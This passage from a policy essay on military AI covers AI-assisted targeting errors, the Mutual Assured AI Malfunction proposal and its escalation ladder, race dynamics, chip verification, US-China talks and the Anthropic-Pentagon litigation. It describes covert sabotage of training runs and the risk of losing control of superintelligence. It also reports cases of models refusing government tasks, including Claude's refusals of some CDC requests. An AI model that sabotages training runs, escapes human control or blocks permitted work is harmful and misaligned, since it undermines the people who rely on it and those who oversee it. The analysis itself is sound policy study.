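People were in the loop in both the operation against the Chinese ship and the strike on the school in Minab, but they caught the mistake only in the ship operation. Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that the military would have chosen the site in advance from intelligence and satellite images, whereas AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that nobody had noticed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that relevant computer systems did not exchange data. The people who approved the strike apparently did not know the site was a school.

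Adding another officer to approve decisions would not have solved this problem. A check is useful if the person making it has separate information, enough time and the authority to stop the operation. Suppose two officers each catch 90 percent of errors. If their checks are independent, one error in 100 gets past both. If both officers read the same AI-written summary and believe the same mistakes in it, as many as one in ten could get through.

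The strongest evidence for independent checks comes from a nuclear false alarm. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off. But officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none of them had detected missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI researcher whom Feng quotes, recommends also checking AI-generated intelligence against several sources. This works only if the sources are independent, so three reports based on one chatbot answer count as one source.

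Experiments support some other measures. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that forced users to think, for instance by making them wait for the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these designs less, which suggests that busy officers would switch them off if they could. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer first and still deferred to the robot, so that step is not enough by itself.

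Labeling AI-written claims and linking them to the original intercepts would have made the mistake about the ship easier to find, though there is little evidence yet on whether officers would follow the links. Schuler reports that different parts of the American military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the tools' output. The Pentagon could measure the problem cheaply by planting false claims in AI-written reports during exercises and counting how many reach a commander. Airports already test their security staff this way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

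## Would rival states sabotage, race or hold back?

A mistake like the one about the Chinese ship could do far more harm if it concerned a rival's AI. Suppose Chinese analysts told President Xi Jinping that an American company was six months away from a system that could disarm China. Xi could order hackers to sabotage the project, spend heavily on China's own, or wait and look for reassurance. An American president would face the same choice if a Chinese project pulled ahead. Governments act on what they believe, so a war could start over a decisive advantage that was never possible.

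### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI.

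Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without touching their nuclear forces, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their power grids. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat their nuclear forces as well, and could then decide what happened to them. Rivals would also have reason to fear that a project's builders would lose control of it, since a misaligned superintelligence would threaten every country. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to want to stop a hurried project whether they think it will succeed or go wrong.

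The threats escalate in four steps. First, spies find out what a project is doing. Second, a hacker or a bribed employee covertly sabotages the training by introducing small errors, so that months of work produce a poor model. If that fails, a state could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's power or cooling. The last step is a missile strike on the building.

Ideally, no state would escalate very far. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any rush to superintelligence has little to gain from trying, and Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. The threat is also more believable than a threat of nuclear war, since disabling computers need not kill anyone. But the threat must depend on how the other state behaves. If China would sabotage American projects no matter how cautious the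 United States was, the threat would give the United States no reason to be cautious.

Under MAIM, a state may have to strike first, in peacetime, based on a guess about where a rival's research is heading. Nuclear deterrence relies instead on the threat of retaliation after an attack, when there is usually little doubt about what has happened.

### When sabotage pays

In a simple model, a state sabotages its rival if p × L > C, where p is the chance it sees of the rival gaining dominance, L is its loss if that happens, and C is the loss it expects from sabotage, including from retaliation. If L is 100 and C is 10, a government that puts p at 0.2 expects to lose 20 by waiting, so it acts. If it puts p at 0.05, it expects to lose only 5, so it waits.

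In this example, the government attacks if p is above 10 percent. No intelligence agency can reliably tell a 5 percent chance from a 20 percent chance when the technology does not exist yet. If the true figure is 5 percent but analysts report 20 percent, the government attacks a rival that would probably never have dominated it. If analysts make the opposite mistake, the government waits when, by its own reckoning, it should attack.

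A state faces greater downsides from acting at each higher rung of the ladder, so it needs stronger suspicions to justify going higher. The figures below for those downsides are invented.

| Action | Cost (C) | Chance of dominance that would justify it, if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly tampering with a training run | 1 | More than 1 percent |
| Openly hacking power or cooling systems | 10 | More than 10 percent |
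| Bombing data centres | 40 | More than 40 percent |

On these figures, secret tampering would be worthwhile even on slight suspicion, and states could be doing a lot of it long before any of them considered a missile strike. But the table assumes that each action removes the danger completely. If hacking the cooling system only cuts the chance of dominance from 20 to 12 percent, it reduces the expected loss by 8 but adds a loss of 10, so it is not worthwhile.

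Nuclear weapons make sabotage riskier. If openly hacking an American data centre carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, with the harm set at 1,000, C would rise from 10 to 60, and China would act only if it thought the chance of American dominance was above 60 percent. But Chinese leaders who thought dominance meant the end of their state might also set L at 1,000, lowering the threshold to 6 percent. Their decision therefore depends heavily on what they expect a dominant United States to do.

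The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. States have since launched preventive strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. This record suggests that a state would hesitate to bomb data centres in the United States or China, which do have them, but it is weaker evidence about covert sabotage.

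### Red lines, hidden chips and slow spies

The threat can work only if the rival knows what would trigger it. A government can see whether tanks have crossed a border, but the automation of AI research has no such clear threshold. The threatening state could set one at the point where AI leads 50 or 90 percent of a company's research, but the two governments would measure that share differently and neither could easily check it.

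Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should communicate their escalation ladders clearly, so that rivals know which actions would bring which response. They also single out "intelligence recursion", their term for AI that improves AI in a self-reinforcing loop, as a danger, which suggests where the line could be drawn. But laboratories are moving towards such a loop gradually, and a company could keep a few people nominally in charge to avoid crossing the line.

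A country can also make sabotage less effective by spreading its chips across many sites and keeping copies of its models at each. In Cotra's simple model of research, if AI did the work and ran on the project's own chips, destroying half of them would halve the speed, so six months of work would take a year. The delay might let the attacker catch up, but it would not stop the project, and the victim would probably build its next data centres underground. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme and made it more secret.

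MAIM's defenders can answer that satellites can find large data centres and that an attacker can repeat a cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to track high-end chips and allow some transparency into data centres. This is a good answer for the huge sites companies use now, but it would be weaker if better software made a dangerous project small enough to run in ordinary buildings.

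Detection may be too slow as well. Even with Anthropic's help, METR took 11 weeks to produce a rough estimate of how much the company's research had sped up. Spies would have to rely on stolen messages and indiscreet employees. If AI research sped up threefold, capability might double every 1.2 months, which would be more than a fourfold increase in 11 weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede these points. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, but setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution. MAIM depends on handling the wicked problems as much as on the cyberattacks. Without shared red lines and decent intelligence, states could still sabotage each other, but they would have trouble limiting sabotage to cases where it was necessary.

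Attacks on data centres could also kill people and start a wider war, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building the centres far from cities. Companies have chosen sites for other reasons. SpaceX's Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis, which has about 600,000 inhabitants.

### The case for racing

A state that doubts sabotage would work may try to build superintelligence first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He has also rejected calls to slow down, arguing that doing so would help China catch up.

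The strategic case can be described as a game between two states that face the same choice. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the first state.

| First state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

The first state gains one point by racing, whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

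Supporters of racing also argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that a long lead would give a country time for safety checks. But a six-month pause would use up most or all of the current American lead. A country that races to build a bigger lead must also be willing to slow down later, when its rivals are most alarmed and its own officials expect to win soon.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race. The first is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. American progress also helps China if Chinese spies can steal the results, which strengthens the objection.

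The second danger is war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but cannot count AI capability in the same way, so each side may overestimate its strength and go to war expecting to win. A country's leaders might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had disabled some of its defences. A race would encourage both sides to automate their forces and would make each fear that the balance was about to shift against it. That fear could make leaders quick to attack even if, as Fearon argues, nuclear retaliation would still work.

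The third danger, loss of control, changes this calculation. Suppose any race carries a chance r that superintelligence escapes human control, an outcome worth −10 to everyone. Racing while the rival holds back is then worth 4 × (1 − r) − 10 × r, or 4 − 14r. Once r exceeds about 7 percent, this falls below 3, the value when both hold back, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If the rival is already racing, the state still does better by racing, assuming that a second racer does not increase the danger. So if both governments took the danger seriously, their main problem would be trusting each other to hold back.

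These numbers are invented, and people disagree widely about r. Someone who puts r at 1 percent will reasonably find the case for racing much stronger than someone who puts it at 20 percent. A second racer would probably also raise r, because companies under pressure cut safety work. That would strengthen the case for holding back even if the other state races.

Two of the three authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already questioned the value of winning in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubted that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they thought cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. The first claim supports the second, because a modest advantage, rather than world domination, would justify only modest risks.

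The case against racing depends heavily on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, so an American sprint might provoke it to start racing. But Chinese companies are working hard on advanced AI, and Beijing could change its policy without announcing it. The case against racing therefore supports talks and American safety rules that cause little delay more strongly than it supports a long pause by the United States alone.

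### How a leader could reassure its rivals

The United States might get far ahead in AI without intending to threaten anyone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the country could persuade rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They think this option is worth comparing with others but do not claim it is the best.

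Fully reassuring China would be very hard but may not be necessary. Before attacking, a Chinese government would have to believe three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample China. Suppose Chinese leaders put the first at 50 percent and the second, if the first is true, at 40 percent, which makes a 20 percent chance of both. Suppose also that they count being trampled as a loss of 100 and sabotaging the American project as a loss of 10. If they are sure of the third, their expected loss from waiting is 20, so they sabotage the project. If they put the third at only 40 percent, the expected loss falls to 8, so they wait.

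A public promise is the simplest way to lower that last figure. Patell and Guest call this "tying hands", because a government loses reputation if it breaks its word. They identify two problems. The first is that shifts in power can change the incentive to keep a promise. A promise is believable if breaking it brings a loss of 5 and a gain of 2, but dominance might raise the gain to 100. Other countries normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. The second is that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

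The other problem is that intentions change. If each of the next three presidents has an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all three keep it is only 51 percent. Leaders may also become more aggressive once domination is within reach. But if China expects to catch up in five years, it needs reassurance only until then.

Steps that make it difficult or impossible to trample on other countries' sovereignty, which Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", would be more convincing than promises. They discuss hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities, and writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour. The second is easy, but a company can quickly rewrite a specification. A rival would also want proof that no unrestricted copy of the model existed elsewhere.

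Hendrycks is more pessimistic, and wrote in a 2025 essay with Adam Khoja that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. That may be true of a rival certain to gain overwhelming power, but real governments face uncertainty, which gives Patell and Guest a good reply. Reassurance and the threat of sabotage can also work together, since a rival that feels safer needs stronger evidence before it attacks.

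### Chips that prove what they are used for

Rival states' promises to hold back would be easier to believe if inspectors could check them. Most proposals for such checks focus on chips, because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and few companies can make them.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one scheme for detecting hidden training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a chip trains a model, it regularly records a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps a full record of the training. Inspectors later pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints and check them against the developer's record. They can rerun short stretches of the training to make sure the record is genuine. Chips used in a hidden run would have fingerprints that matched nothing the developer had declared.

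Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run used 10 percent of a country's chips, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. If it used 1 percent, the inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a 95 percent chance. But sampling only works for chips that the inspectors know about, so someone would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

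A trusted computer can also help verify where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take no more than five milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating chips' built-in software to add a location feature.

| What inspectors want to know | Method | State of the method |
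|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are and roughly how powerful | Satellite images of power and cooling equipment | Works now, with wide margins of error |
| Where a particular chip is | Timed messages | Feasible, but only for chips with the feature |
| Whether a chip helped train a large undeclared model | Fingerprints and inspections | A proposal that would need new rules and cooperation |
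| Whether a model is working on weapons | Inspectors inside the company or ministry | No dependable method from outside |

The last row is the most important for military competition and the hardest to fill. Because the technology is dual-use, neither the location nor the fingerprints would show whether a model was designing a motor for a drone or for a washing machine. Even a perfect check on training would not detect a state using an approved model to develop weapons.

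The two governments would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied installing. Beijing might see little difference between a chip that reports to foreign inspectors and a chip with a back door. Engineers from both countries could design and examine the checking equipment together, but that would take years of cooperation that has barely started.

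A modest agreement is possible with current tools. Two governments could declare their largest data centres, compare the declarations with satellite images and invite outside evaluators to examine leading models, as METR has done at Anthropic. This would make a very large secret project harder to hide and give each side's analysts better evidence than rumours, but it would not rule out secret projects.

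### What the United States and China have agreed

The talks have not gone that far. US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear launch decisions. Under Trump, discussions of AI resumed as part of trade diplomacy. China's commerce ministry described talks in September 2026 as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

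At those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). American officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Just before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump expected no new guardrails and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

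The two leaders nevertheless agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue".

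If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, a quick call over the channel might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. The channel also could not settle whether a broken training run was an accident or sabotage, because a government that had secretly sabotaged it would have strong reason to deny it.

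Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips for China. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi had called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

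The next day, Bessent was more specific in a television interview, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then said the agreement covered "major military actions", which is much narrower. A drone that chooses a truck as its target by itself would break the first version but probably not the second, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

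Neither version limits how fast the two countries develop AI or lets either one inspect the other's data centres, so the agreement does little to reassure a government that fears a rival's breakthrough. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

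## Who may limit the military use of commercial AI

Trump and Xi can promise to keep people involved in military decisions, but private companies build most of the advanced models, and most of their customers are civilians. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon declared the company a security risk under two laws. One federal court has struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

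### What a company can control

Because the technology is dual-use, a model trained to refuse an officer who asks which lorries moved overnight would probably refuse a freight company too. A contract can treat the two customers differently, but the supplier usually cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it has to trust the military to keep to the terms.

National security customers use a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, over which Anthropic has much less control, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

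| Restriction | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model refuse some tasks | Also shapes behaviour, but Anthropic can change it only by supplying a new model |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Full set of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

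A company has even less control if it publishes its model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Once people download it, the company cannot take it back.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and its security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

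That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The court in Washington gave the example of a system in which Claude might be able to identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the weapon. The terms would apparently have allowed Claude to suggest targets to an officer who really makes the decision.

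Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can already buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine data on the movements of millions of people, more than any team of analysts could study, into a profile of each person. Every purchase might be lawful even if Congress never considered such profiling.

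Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, who led its side of the talks, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the question to the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

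### The break

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with treating it as essential to national defence.

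Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others that relied on it had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

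The war with Iran began the following day, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. In a memo on 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice the same day that it was a supply-chain risk.

### The California judgment

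Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that different courts review. Judge Lin suspended the measures under her review on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin held that this means covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not an open refusal to sign a contract. Anthropic cannot change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. By the summer the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin answered that many other software suppliers could do the same.

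Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and Pentagon regulations require. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the government's records contained no such analysis. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence of retaliation included Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's complaint about its hostility in the press. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

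Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so her judgment does not require it to buy Claude.

### The ruling in Washington

The second designation relied on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review it. On 25 September a panel of the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

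| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Free speech | The government punished criticism | The government objected to a contract term, not to opinions |
| Notice to Anthropic | Came too late | Urgency justified later notice, and any error was harmless |
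| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it could deny the Pentagon a function that the Pentagon considers authorised and necessary. The lack of a remote off switch did not rule this out, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic will train.

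Katsas also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one known case, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is weak evidence about military use because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires deliberate subversion and deceit (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). By the same reasoning, a library rule against "defacing, tearing or otherwise altering" books would not apply to a librarian who openly mends a page. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have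 to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority has a reasonable textual argument, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". But its reading is so broad that the Pentagon could call almost any leading AI company a risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The main limit would be the secretary's own judgement.

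The two courts did not directly contradict each other on the statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But Lin thought the government acted to punish criticism, while Katsas thought it acted because of a contract dispute.

### Appeals

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and contractors' use of Claude in unrelated business.

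On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar objection on behalf of computer and communications companies, though CCIA had already supported Anthropic in court. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

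Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and judges often defer to the government on national security in wartime. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation, partly because of the "active military conflict".

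### The case for the government

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once its product is part of military systems.

There is a precedent for the worry that a businessman could make decisions, wise or not, about another country's war. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to guide drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, and Elon Musk refused to extend coverage there.

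Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because a planner who depends on a model needs to know that it will work during an operation. Katsas wrote of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing missions to fail. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's conduct gives that fear little support, since it had been dropping restrictions during the talks. But a new chief executive could add restrictions, and the Pentagon cannot easily replace a model during a war.

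### The case for the supplier

A company that knows its product's weaknesses has good reason to refuse a use that could kill people. Few people would accuse an engine maker of trying to control the air force for warning that its engines might fail above a certain temperature. MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026) quotes a brief in which Anthropic said that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems" and that he instead disagreed with two narrow contractual limits.

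Restricting AI to lawful uses is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive branch interprets much of the law on surveillance and war for itself, often in secret. Hegseth can also rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use therefore agrees to uses that a future administration may authorise, probably without the supplier ever hearing about them.

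Both arguments are strong, and they conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government's argument justifies buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a much weaker justification for a boycott of Anthropic by every military contractor. Anthropic's argument is strongest while other companies sell comparable models. If one company were far ahead, its refusal would be close to a veto, and the fear that a company could overpower states would be harder to dismiss.

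### What other companies accepted

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. The company agreed to all lawful uses but said it had kept limits similar to Anthropic's, and it published parts of the contract. Google left Project Maven in 2018. In 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it reportedly signed a classified agreement.

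| Company | General rule | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most military uses | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose, according to press reports | Models "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight; no veto for Google |
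| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so the limit may allow much that Anthropic's would have prohibited. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit later by changing its policy.

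OpenAI also runs its models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has staff with security clearances working with the Pentagon. It argues that a model in a distant data centre cannot steer a fully autonomous weapon. That is probably true of a drone whose communications are jammed, but software in a headquarters could still choose targets and send drones to attack them. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

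If OpenAI's filters work as it describes, however, the company has more technical control over military use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The filters could also block a request in the middle of an operation, which is what Katsas feared. The Pentagon accepted that risk from OpenAI but punished Anthropic, mainly for the terms it wanted in writing.

### Controls on chips

Governments can also limit who gets the hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese military modernisation. The policy has changed often. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, but in November 2026 the United States tightened restrictions again.

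Smugglers get some chips through anyway. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, prosecutors disclosed that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of which workers had relabelled with a fake company's name. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers, in which dummy machines replaced the real ones during inspections.

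The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those chips were about as powerful as Nvidia's H100, 140,000 of them would have 1.7 times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

Even so, the export controls have probably helped keep China's total computing power well below America's. They work best against projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, but do little about a drone that needs one cheap computer, as the Nvidia parts in Russian drones show. A rule about shipping hardware also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. When China obtains a chip legally, the controls provide no way to know whether it will run a hospital's software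 or an army's.

### Models that anyone can download

ChatBIT, a Chinese intelligence tool built on Meta's Llama, shows that a licence can do little to prevent military use once a model's weights are public. Meta's terms prohibited such use when researchers adapted the model. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no way to stop it. In November 2024, within days of the news, the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

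Chinese companies now publish many of the best open models themselves. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military support vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's AI to drive itself. An American company could not have prevented this by changing the licence for its own models.

Open models also attract armies that want to be independent of their suppliers. A unit can run one on a ship or in a bunker without an internet connection, train it on secret documents and keep using it after a quarrel with the company that made it. American contractors have adapted OpenAI's open models for military work. An army that uses open models gives up some capability, because they trail the best private ones, and it has to find their faults itself.

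In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it days before companies had to comply. A rule like this could make it illegal to sell a private model to a foreign army, but the army could still steal it. A ban on publishing weights would have to come before a model's release, and it would bind only companies in the country that passed it.

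### Exemptions for defence

Laws that limit civilian AI often leave out the armed forces. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and EU lawmakers considered international humanitarian law more suitable for regulating weapons.

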